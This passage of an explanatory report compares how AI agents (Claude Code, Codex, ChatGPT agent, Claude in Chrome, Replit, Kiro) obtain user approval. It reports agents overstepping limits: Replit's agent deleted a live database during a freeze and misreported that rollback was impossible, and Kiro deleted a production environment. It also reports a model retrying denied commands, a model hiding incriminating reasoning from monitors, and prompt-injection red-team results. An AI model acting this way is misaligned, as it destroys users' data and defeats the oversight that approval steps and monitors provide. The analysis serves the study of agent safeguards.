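Users also chose their mode in May and June, when auto mode was still optional. Those who switched it on may have had newer models, different tasks or better backups. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that an allow rule let through without anyone reviewing them. A model graded the sessions, so it could have missed the same kinds of harm as the automated check. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't remove any of these biases.

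Anthropic concludes that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles prompts. The study with testers supports that fairly well, and the flagged sessions add a little support. Neither shows that auto mode is safer than a careful expert working on a familiar system. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

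Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature that covers fewer actions. Codex runs in a sandbox and needs approval only for actions that go beyond it, such as writing to an outside folder. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate agent can approve or deny these requests in the user's place, while the sandbox's limits on files and network access stay the same. An independent guide, *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), also says that changing the reviewer doesn't widen the agent's permissions.

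OpenAI argues that the agent doing the work shouldn't judge its own requests, because it is trying to complete the task and may treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. A separate reviewer has no task to finish. Anthropic separates the two roles for much the same reason.

Codex's sandbox enforces a limit on what commands can do, so no model has to judge the commands that run inside it. Claude Code's check also reviews commands that would stay inside the project, so more depends on its decisions. Claude Code users can add a sandbox to limit the damage from a command that the check wrongly allows.

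One published test compares the two products. Anthropic commissioned the research firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which text from outside was meant to turn the agent against its user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But the latest Claude models resisted almost as well in bypass mode, without the check, where the average success rate was 0.09 per cent. The auto mode result therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance, and the test provides little evidence of what the check adds. In Codex, Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

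Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, look for harmful actions that the automated check would allow. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic cases fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo designed these cases to find weaknesses, so the rate in everyday use may be quite different.

Michael and Roesner (2026) are more critical of such reviewers in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including Codex but not Claude Code, and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that gave them little transparency or control. This criticism only partly applies to Claude Code, because users can print the check's full list of rules and add their own. But in most sessions a block comes with only the name of the rule it matched, and users get no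 explanation of why the check allowed a command.

### What users still control

Users who no longer approve each command can still set rules in advance. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, includes two examples. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he doesn't want the agent to speak for him.

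But deny rules can't express many of the restrictions users want, because they match things like command names, file paths or web domains. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written in Claude Code's instruction files. An automated classifier estimated that the built-in controls could enforce 16.6 per cent of them, and human reviewers thought this was far too high. "Never commit secrets", for example, concerns what a file contains, which deny rules don't check. Auto mode can help here because its check also reads the instruction file and can assess whether a command would break such a rule, though either the agent or the check can get it wrong.

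People may also avoid deciding in advance what to allow. A third group in Yan's experiment set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and later approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 such actions without depending on people to pay attention later, as "ask" rules do.

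Users can also interrupt the agent. In February 2026, a month before auto mode, Anthropic published research on how people supervise Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, that share rose to over 40 per cent, and interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 per cent of work steps. *The human in the loop illusion*, published in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that these patterns matter more than the headline approval rate and contradict the claim that nobody reviews anything.

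The rise in interruptions doesn't prove that experienced users are more watchful. With manual approval, a user can stop the agent by refusing the next prompt, but with automatic approval they can only interrupt it, so some interruptions probably replace refusals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the shift to automatic approval may reflect users adjusting the product to preferences they already had. The research also doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

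But auto mode gives users less reason to watch. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. One Nuro engineer runs three or four sessions at once and has left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. He could have stopped it at any time but was presumably asleep. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so an absent user has to respond less often.

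The user's remaining control is to review the result, which matters most for changes that skip the check. In the online shop example, code that deletes customers' orders begins as an ordinary edit in the project folder, so auto mode allows it without running the check. The check blocks releases to live systems by default, but it will probably allow one that the developer specifically requests.

Reviewing finished code is a different skill from reviewing commands. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers find unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes take passing tests as proof that it is correct. It adds that researchers know little about whether developers who review code carefully also look closely at the actions an agent asks to take. Auto mode is based on the assumption that people will review code well once they no longer have to review commands.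 That is plausible, because people have more time to read a pull request than a dialog in the middle of a task, but Anthropic's figures don't test it.

Some users go back to manual approval for part of their work. A cloud engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode when a session can change the company's live systems, and checks each tool call by hand. The testers caught few commands, but he has advantages they lacked. He works in short sessions on systems he knows, and he switches to manual approval when he expects danger.

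## ChatGPT's agent: a model that decides when to ask for confirmation

Claude Code's software blocks most risky commands until a rule, a second model or the user approves them. OpenAI's web-browsing agent depends mostly on confirmation requests, and the model doing the work decides which of its actions the user should approve. Fixed rules are harder to write for a browser because, while a shell command names an operation, the agent's tool call on a web page may contain little more than an instruction to click a certain point on the screen.

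### From Operator to Codex and ChatGPT Work

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a research preview for a limited group of users. Its safety report, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), describes a model that looks at screenshots of a browser and uses a cursor and keyboard as a person would. OpenAI later replaced that model with a version of its reasoning model o3 that had extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, combined Operator's browser with deep research and a terminal for running code, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

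OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still listed the product's confirmations and other safeguards in September 2026. But OpenAI has marked its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated and points readers to newer products for agentic work. By August 2026 it was offering its models in Codex and ChatGPT Work as well as in ordinary chats (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). In September it released GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, along with changes to Codex meant to speed up its computer use. Later that month it described "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

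The basic design has stayed the same through these changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the deployed agent receives a written confirmation policy on when it must pause for approval, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages.

### Which safeguards software enforces

The confirmation policy is an instructed limit. OpenAI puts it in the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's request, and trains the model to follow it. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI keeps the policy in text so that it can correct the policy quickly and so that developers who build on the model can adapt it. Two products built on the same model may therefore ask for confirmation at different points.

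Whether the agent hands the browser over to the user depends partly on the model. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes a takeover mode, in which the agent asks the user to type passwords and payment details and takes no screenshots while they do. The model has to detect when the user is needed, but it can't log in if it doesn't have the password. This protection ends when a shop keeps the user signed in and stores their card.

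In watch mode, software triggers the pause. When Operator was on certain sites, such as email services, it stopped automatically if the user became inactive or left the page. In ChatGPT agent, once the browser entered a sensitive context such as a bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the run. OpenAI doesn't explain how the product recognised a sensitive context. Watch mode also checks whether the user is present, but a user can keep a page open without paying attention to it.

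Users can also interrupt the agent, take over the browser or stop a task at any time, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent*. The stop button should work even if the model is confused, because the software that runs the loop can stop sending actions, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

Other safeguards are also split between the model's training and separate software. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions and other high-risk tasks, and it refused 94 per cent of them in a test on artificial examples. Software blocked certain websites and restricted what ChatGPT agent's terminal could fetch from the internet. Operator also had a separate monitor that paused the agent when a screen seemed to contain a prompt injection. The monitor missed one of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens.

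### One pair of shoes

OpenAI explains its policy with the example of buying a pair of shoes. Suppose a user asks for grey running shoes in size 42, under €100, from a shop where they have an account.

| Step | What the user sees | Should the agent ask? | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the shoes | The browser at work | No | Nothing to undo |
| Log in | A request to take over | Yes, the user types the password | Yes, by logging out |
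| Put the shoes in the basket | The basket page | No | Yes |
| Enter a new delivery address | A form | Yes, if the user hasn't agreed to share it | No, once the shop has received it |
| Enter card details | A request to take over | Yes, the user types them | Only partly, by deleting the card |
| Place the order | A question about the order | Yes, before the click | Only if the shop accepts a cancellation or return |

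The last row matters most. Before it clicks, the agent should write something like "I'm ready to order the grey shoes in size 42 for €89. Shall I go ahead?" Unlike a permission prompt, this question includes only the details the model selected. If the shop has already ticked a box for a paid delivery club, the model may miss it and leave it out of the question. The user would then find out only by reading the checkout page.

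Some shops shorten the checkout for returning customers, so a button marked "Continue" might place the order at once with a stored card. If the model mistakes it for a button that leads to the next page of the form, it will click without asking for confirmation. The user will find out from the shop's email, and by then only the shop can cancel the order.

The agent may also need an answer when the user is away. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue of agents, lists checkout as a step that needs the user. It also records that the agent can ask for feedback and, in some cases, continue without a reply. Continuing is harmless if the question was about a minor preference, such as a shade of grey, but it would defeat the purpose of a confirmation request. The entry doesn't specify in which cases the agent continues.

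When a user says no, the model receives that answer as more text. OpenAI's confirmation scores measure whether the model asks, but not whether it follows the answer. The closest evidence comes from tests of Auto-review, Codex's automated check. After a denial, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. OpenAI saw no such attempts from Astra. Either model might be more likely to comply with a denial from a person, but these tests don't cover that.

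### How often the model asks

OpenAI measures recall, the share of cases requiring confirmation in which the model asked for it. It tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, such as sending emails and deleting calendar events, and found an average recall of 92 per cent. Later system cards add separate scores for the most serious actions. The newest of these scores are in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

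| | General | Purchases and payments | High-stakes messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | not reported | not reported |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The general score has barely changed in eighteen months, although the models have improved greatly at almost everything else. The test may be part of the reason. OpenAI says ChatGPT agent's true rate is higher than the measured 91.0 per cent because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation, but it gives no corrected figure. It also doesn't establish that the 2025 and 2026 tests contain the same tasks, so differences of one or two points mean little.

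Over 100 consequential actions, a recall of 93 per cent leaves about seven that go ahead without a question. For 100 purchases at 98 per cent, the expected number is two. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

or 87 per cent. Somebody who has the agent buy ten things a year would face a chance of about 18 per cent. Even a perfect score needs some caution, because OpenAI rounds the 2026 figures to two decimals and 1.00 could hide one miss in 200.

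Most of these misses would do no harm, since the agent usually does what the user wanted. OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected use. It made 13 errors, eight of which users could have reversed within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. If Operator failed to ask in 8 per cent of cases like these five, 0.4 serious errors per 100 tasks would occur without the user getting a chance to stop them.

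That estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to its failures to ask for confirmation. One misunderstanding can cause both. When the model fails to recognise that clicking "Continue" places an order, it orders too early and doesn't ask first.

OpenAI also reports, without showing the calculation, that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by approximately 90 per cent. That figure is close to the recall of 92 per cent, and the two can match only if users spot nearly every mistake when the agent asks for confirmation. If users caught only about 60 per cent, as Yan's participants did with clearly worded requests, confirmations would stop about 55 per cent of the errors (0.92 × 0.60). That would still be useful, but the reduction would probably be smaller over a longer series of requests, as users' attention falls.

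The scores also depend on OpenAI's list of risky actions. An agent that declines a client's meeting invitation without asking may upset its user, but it loses no points if declining invitations isn't on the list.

### What happened when the tasks were harder

For Astra, OpenAI reported how often tasks ended badly, such as with an unauthorised purchase, an unwanted message or a leak of private data. This is closer to what users care about. The model worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and other workplace software. OpenAI made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

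The confirmation policy cut the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs that ended badly from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, but Astra's only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. For unauthorised transactions alone, the rate fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent for Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for Astra. A page of instructions can evidently prevent many bad outcomes, especially for a model that has a high rate of them without it. Astra presumably learned much of the policy's content in training, so adding the policy to its instructions helps less. Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3 per cent without the policy and 4.5 per cent with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

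In July, Sol scored 98 per cent for confirming purchases and payments, yet 7.4 per cent of its runs in the September transaction tests ended in an unauthorised transaction. The two numbers measure different things on different tasks, but a user with an ambiguous request and a confusing website should still expect worse results than the July score suggests. Astra's 4.3 per cent likewise comes from difficult tasks and is not an estimate for everyday shopping.

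### The questions a user never sees

A user who receives 20 sensible questions in a week can't tell whether the agent should have asked 20 or 23. Unnecessary questions annoy users, but missing ones don't appear in the conversation, so a user's impression of the agent's judgement is based entirely on the times it asked. With a permission prompt, users can at least know the rule and test it by requesting an action that should trigger it. They could test a confirmation policy the same way, but a model that asks today may not ask next week, when the page looks different.

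Users who watch the agent can notice some of the times it fails to ask. Futurism quotes an early Operator user who complained that it "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". This is only one complaint, and it is more about help than approval, but the user could make it only because they had watched the agent struggle.

OpenAI lists among the risks of ChatGPT agent that it "fails to get user confirmation when it should", and names two safeguards, user confirmations and watch mode. Confirmations can't do much in this case, since they are what has failed. Watch mode can help because it doesn't depend on the model requesting confirmation, but it applies only in sensitive contexts, which may not include a shoe shop.

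ChatGPT agent keeps a visible trace of everything it does, according to the AI Agent Index, so users can check afterwards whether it failed to ask for confirmation when it should have. This is reasonable for a short purchase but tedious for a long job. In simulations based on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, OpenAI found that Astra took about 40 minutes per task. Few people will read through a record of 40 minutes of work to find one action that needed confirmation.

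A second model could do that reading. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for misaligned behaviour, which gives users some protection that doesn't depend on Astra's own judgement. But the monitor checks for misbehaviour in general, and it is unclear whether ordering the wrong shoes would count. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so any monitor that relies on that reasoning is less dependable.

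### Would fixed rules do better?

A good argument for OpenAI's design is that fixed rules would ask too often and still miss important actions. Shops label the decisive button "Buy now", "Reserve", "Continue" or an equivalent in another language, such as Finnish, so a rule based on labels would miss some of them. Requiring approval for every click would close those gaps, but ordering the shoes might then take 30 approvals, and few users would read them all.

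Rules also handle context badly. The same "Send" button can send a note to the user or a complaint to the whole company. A request to reorder last month's coffee may give the agent all the approval it needs, while a request to "sort out dinner" doesn't. A model can take these differences into account, and according to OpenAI's figures, it usually does so correctly.

OpenAI also treats unnecessary questions as a fault. In its tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, it classed "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" as a deceptive behaviour. Recall measures only how often the model asks when it should, so assessing this fault also requires the share of its questions that were necessary.

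The defence is a good argument against replacing the model's judgement with rules, but a weaker one against adding a few rules for actions that software can recognise reliably, most obviously payment. Users who don't let shops store their card already have such a rule, because the agent can't complete a card payment until they take over the browser and type the number. This interrupts them once per purchase and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Email is harder because a signed-in account can send messages without any further credential, so the user depends on the model's requests for confirmation, and on watch mode where it applies.

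### Claude's browser extension

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude use websites in the user's own browser, instead asks the user to approve a plan before it starts. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the plan names the websites Claude will use and the approach it will take. The user can approve it or click "Make changes", which rejects the plan so that the user can ask for another. After approval, Claude works independently within the plan, but it must ask again to use an unlisted website and still checks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file.

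The list of websites is the valuable part of the plan because software can check a web address against it, whereas somebody has to interpret whether a click fits "compare prices and choose the best offer". Anthropic doesn't describe how the extension applies the plan, so software may not enforce even the list. If it does, the limit holds even when the model misjudges the situation. Suppose the plan for the shoes names the shop and one review site, and a review contains a hidden instruction to open a third site and paste in the user's address. Claude would need new permission to open that site, but the list wouldn't stop it from posting the address in a review on the approved review site.

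By November 2026 most users no longer got this plan. Only the "classic" side panel still shows it, and the guide describes that panel for Enterprise customers whose administrators haven't enabled the newer version. The newer version runs as a session of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and Claude may ask a question or two before it starts. Users who choose manual approval can allow one action, allow everything on the current website, or refuse. But Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* confirms that the panel starts in "Automatically approve" mode. This mode works much like auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic has thus moved from a boundary that the user approves in advance towards having a model judge each case.

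Some of Anthropic's limits are stricter than OpenAI's. The guide prohibits purchases in every mode, so Claude could fill the basket, but the user would have to take the irreversible step of placing the order. However, Anthropic's Chrome Web Store listing, *Claude*, says that Claude asks before making a purchase.

An August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibited permanent deletions, such as emptying the trash. By November, the guide allowed them with the user's explicit permission, which it requires "regardless of your permission mode". But it also says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in "Skip all approvals" mode. Both statements can be true only if deletions are an exception to that mode, which the guide doesn't state. Anthropic advises users to stay close and review what Claude does, or switch back to manual approval, when a task involves money, important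 files or messages sent in their name.

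## Replit and Amazon's Kiro: when a limit or an approval step did not prevent damage

Two incidents in 2025 also involved damage from permanent deletion, which Claude's browser extension now allows with the user's permission. In July, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing without permission. In December, according to press reports, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted the environment of a live service, although Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Developers call the live version of a program and its data "production", as opposed to the copy they experiment on.

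### Nine days with Replit's agent

Replit is an online service where people build and publish apps, largely by telling an agent in ordinary language what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin used it to make an app for SaaStr, the community for software entrepreneurs that he founded. According to SaaStr's own account, after nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. In a post dated 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin dated the deletion to the previous day.

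Most of the details come from Lemkin and his company. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the agent had deleted production data, which he said "should never be possible".

Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). His screenshots, described by SFist (2025), show the agent admitting it had ignored a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. In effect, Lemkin was trying to create a plan review and a permission prompt using only written instructions.

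According to SaaStr, Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Fortune describes the "code and action freeze" as a protective measure for production systems, which makes it sound like a setting in Replit.

The app used one database for both development and live data, and the agent could write to it during ordinary work. SaaStr admits it never suspected this. Replit's other apps had the same setup, as the company acknowledged when it later announced separate databases, in a post excerpted by PulseAugur.

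The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, but this is weak evidence of the cause. In the question Tom's Hardware quotes, Lemkin had already accused the agent of deleting the database without permission during a freeze, and a language model can easily write a confession that matches an accusation. The agent also claimed to have destroyed "months of work", which seems inconsistent with a project in its ninth day.

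More importantly, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself. SaaStr calls the recovery successful but doesn't state how many records were restored. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject.

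Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. He is right to, because an undo function helps only users who know it exists, and he had asked an unreliable source. If he had accepted the answer and started again, the loss would have been permanent.

### Eleven warnings and one credential

Lemkin's eleven warnings were a limit set by instructing the model, so they could affect only what the model wrote. When it wrote a destructive command, Replit's software sent the database that command without the conversation, using a credential that allowed deletion.

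If the model had been using a read-only credential, the database would have returned an error and deleted nothing, however the model phrased the command.

An invented figure shows how the difference grows over a long project. Suppose a model respects a freeze in 99.9 per cent of the steps at which it could break it, and its failures are independent of each other. Over 1,000 such steps, the chance of at least one breach is

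1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. Repeating the warning may raise the 99.9 per cent, and newer models may well start higher, but the chance of a breach still rises with every step. On the route that a missing credential closes, the chance stays at zero.

The model also had conflicting instructions. In the same post of 18 July, Lemkin wrote that he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages that day. The conversation therefore contained both a freeze and requests for changes, and the model had to determine which applied at each step.

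Credentials, like deny rules, can't enforce every restriction a user wants. Taking away write access to the only database would also have stopped the legitimate work.

Replit failed one of the five working tests, the one about enforcement. A separate production database that the agent couldn't write to is the single change that would have prevented the damage. A planning mode would not have been enough, because Lemkin was building that day and would have had to leave that mode to do so.

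### What Replit changed

Within days, Masad announced separate databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. The separation began as a beta for new apps, according to a summary of Replit's announcement. Replit did not shut down its older shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the incident.

By November 2026, Replit had documented that the agent cannot modify the production database. In the agent's sessions, the standard database connection leads to the development database, and the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. If this description is accurate, the limit is enforced, and under this setup the July 2025 command would have destroyed only test data.

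Publishing a new version can still change live data, because Replit applies changes in the database's structure to production. It flags changes that could remove data, lets users try them on a copy, and waits for approval. If a user renames the column "phone" to "mobile", the software may detect only that one column has disappeared and another has appeared. Replit therefore asks the user to confirm the rename and warns that it will otherwise drop the data. This is much better than asking users to approve a raw command in the middle of a task, because the request is rare and states the consequence, but a careless click could still delete every phone number.

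The published app also has its own write access to production, so the agent's code can damage data there even if the agent has no credential. If the agent writes a function that removes inactive members and its definition of "inactive" includes paying customers, the app will delete them once the user publishes it. Users can also connect a database from another company, which Replit's guarantee about its own production database may not cover.

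Since October 2026, Replit has also offered a Monitoring Agent that investigates problems in live apps, according to Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Users normally review and publish its fixes, but an experimental setting publishes them automatically after the agent validates them.

Now that the databases are separate, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the code and the development database but not the production database. Replit keeps a continuous history of the production database, for seven days by default, and users can restore it to any second in that period. Users can turn this history off. A restore also discards everything written after the chosen time, so someone who notices at 4 p.m. that rows disappeared at 10 a.m. would lose six hours of new orders by going back to 9:59 a.m.

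Replit introduced its planning mode on 5 September 2025. Its current state is unclear because Replit's documentation from mid-November 2026 describes planning in two different ways. In the guide to Plan mode, users switch on a toggle, plan without changes to code or data, and click "Build here" to approve. Another guide describes planning "without a separate mode" and advises users to say explicitly when they want a plan without implementation.

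In the latter case, "wait before implementing" is again only an instruction to the agent, much like Lemkin's freeze. Ignoring it would do far less damage now that the agent can't write to production. SaaStr had already doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze, since the mode stops the agent from building only while the user stays in it.

### Kiro and thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

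Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, launched Kiro in July 2025. Kiro writes code from specifications that the user can edit, much as Copilot Workspace did. These specifications describe what a program should do, but they don't determine which live systems the agent may delete. Neither the original press report nor Amazon's reply mentions a specification in connection with the December incident.

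The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* (20 February 2026) cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro make changes in mid-December and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the set of servers and settings that a program runs on. Rebuilding one from scratch is a normal way to repair a test system, but it makes a live service unavailable to customers. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

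Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in these cases they did not. One senior employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejected the report in a public post. It attributed the disruption to a misconfigured role (a set of access rights that a person or program can use) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. The Decoder reports that the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the disruption. In the post, Amazon called it brief but didn't give its duration or address the claim that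 Kiro chose to delete the environment.

The Financial Times also reported that Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The statements are compatible if the earlier event affected an internal system, in which case the dispute is about how far the damage reached.

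Both sides have an interest in how the incident is explained. Amazon sells Kiro, and some of its employees doubted the company's push for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding every week. The newspaper's sources were anonymous. But the accounts overlap a good deal. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, though it calls this a coincidence, and that someone's access was too broad. It later made peer review mandatory for production access, which fits the employees' claim that nobody had needed a second approval.

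On the reported facts, the outage required both an excessive role and Kiro's decision to delete the environment, so Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI error" leaves out one of the causes. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and the excessive role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had decided differently. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but this doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to. Although Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, it published no mistake rates for work done with or without them.

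### What "asks by default" leaves open

Amazon's other main argument is that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, a spokesperson made this point and said that "Kiro puts developers in control" and that users configure what it may do. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

Asking for authorisation and restricting permissions are separate safeguards, because the cloud service checks the agent's credentials whether or not the agent asked first. Excessive access explains why the deletion succeeded, but not why nobody stopped Kiro beforehand.

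Amazon hasn't said whether Kiro asked for approval. The engineer may have configured it to act without prompts, which would fit the senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention". In that case, Kiro failed the test of asking before an irreversible step because of a setting its user chose. Or Kiro may have asked and the engineer may have approved, perhaps because the dialog showed a command without making clear that it would affect a live system. Then the default approval step worked as Amazon describes but didn't prevent the damage, because the engineer didn't notice the problem.

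In either case, AWS failed the enforcement test, because its software did not apply the limit that Amazon "expected" on the engineer's permissions. Lemkin knew that his limit was an instruction, but the people at AWS seem to have relied on a restriction that wasn't in place.

Giving the agent a role that cannot delete production environments would have prevented the damage here. For the occasional necessary deletion, engineers could use a separate role that requires a colleague's approval.

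Amazon chose mandatory peer review instead, which depends on the reviewer noticing the danger. People did this poorly in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, but a colleague reviewing one request to delete a live service has a far easier task than a tester reading the fiftieth prompt.

Amazon's retail business took a similar step in March 2026. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". According to Fortune (2026), someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause. It said its systems had let a team's error have a broader impact than it should have. Unlike "user error", that explanation attributes part of the fault to the design of the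 systems.

### Who should answer for the damage

The Verge titled its report on the December outage *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers a theory of why this happens. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person near an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure over which they had little control.

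One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became extreme and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct it. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

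Elish adds that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, only the pilot can have failed when a handover goes wrong. An approval dialog can shift blame in the same way. If a product counts as safe because it asks for approval, any damage after the user approves is treated as the user's mistake, even if the dialog gave them little information.

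She is writing about public perception of fault, not legal liability, and she doesn't claim that operators are blameless or that every accident follows this pattern. In the 1980s, for example, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, and the blame fell on the manufacturer.

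The opposing view is that whoever grants access and approves an action should answer for the result. Aviation law takes this position. A US federal rule that Elish quotes makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this. There are good reasons for such a rule. A model can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so responsibility has to rest with people. The person who grants access often knows best what the data are worth, and will take more care if they face consequences for granting it carelessly.

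This argument is strongest when the person knew what they were granting and had a safer option. An engineer who knowingly gives an agent the right to delete a live system, and switches off its approval prompts, should answer for that decision. But Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that somebody didn't know how much access the role gave. If that was the engineer, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever configured the role, whom Amazon hasn't identified, and to the managers who let AI tools inherit their operators' permissions.

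In the Replit case, Lemkin, the human nearest to the agent, largely escaped blame. He told his story first, and Masad accepted that the platform was at fault. That was mostly fair, since Replit could have separated the databases and Lemkin couldn't have enforced a freeze. But Lemkin bears some responsibility too, because he kept live records in an app whose agent, by his own account, was "constantly ignoring code freezes". The agent's dramatic apology only confused the question of who was responsible. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who counted "blaming the computer" among the barriers to accountability, and an apology from a model encourages people to do that.

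Granting access and approving a single action also deserve different weight. A person can take time to think before granting access once, and can revoke it later, but often has only seconds to approve an action and sees only what the dialog displays. People can reasonably be held to a deliberate grant of access if the product made its scope clear. Clicking to approve an unclear command is much weaker evidence that they accepted the risk, particularly if the vendor could have removed the danger with a safer default.

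A vendor's terms of service may divide the loss differently, because a contract can make customers responsible for actions in their accounts even if they didn't understand them. Amazon was publicly defending Kiro when it said that users configure it, not stating a contractual term. Amazon was also the vendor, employer and operator in the outage it was discussing, so its statement doesn't settle what an outside customer could claim after approving the same deletion.

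## Experiments on whether editing and approving improve results

The incidents at Replit and Amazon show how a written limit or an approval step can fail, but not how often editing a plan or approving an action improves the result. Experiments can measure this because the researchers know which plans and actions are wrong, and can compare people who could edit or approve them with people who couldn't.

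### Six everyday tasks

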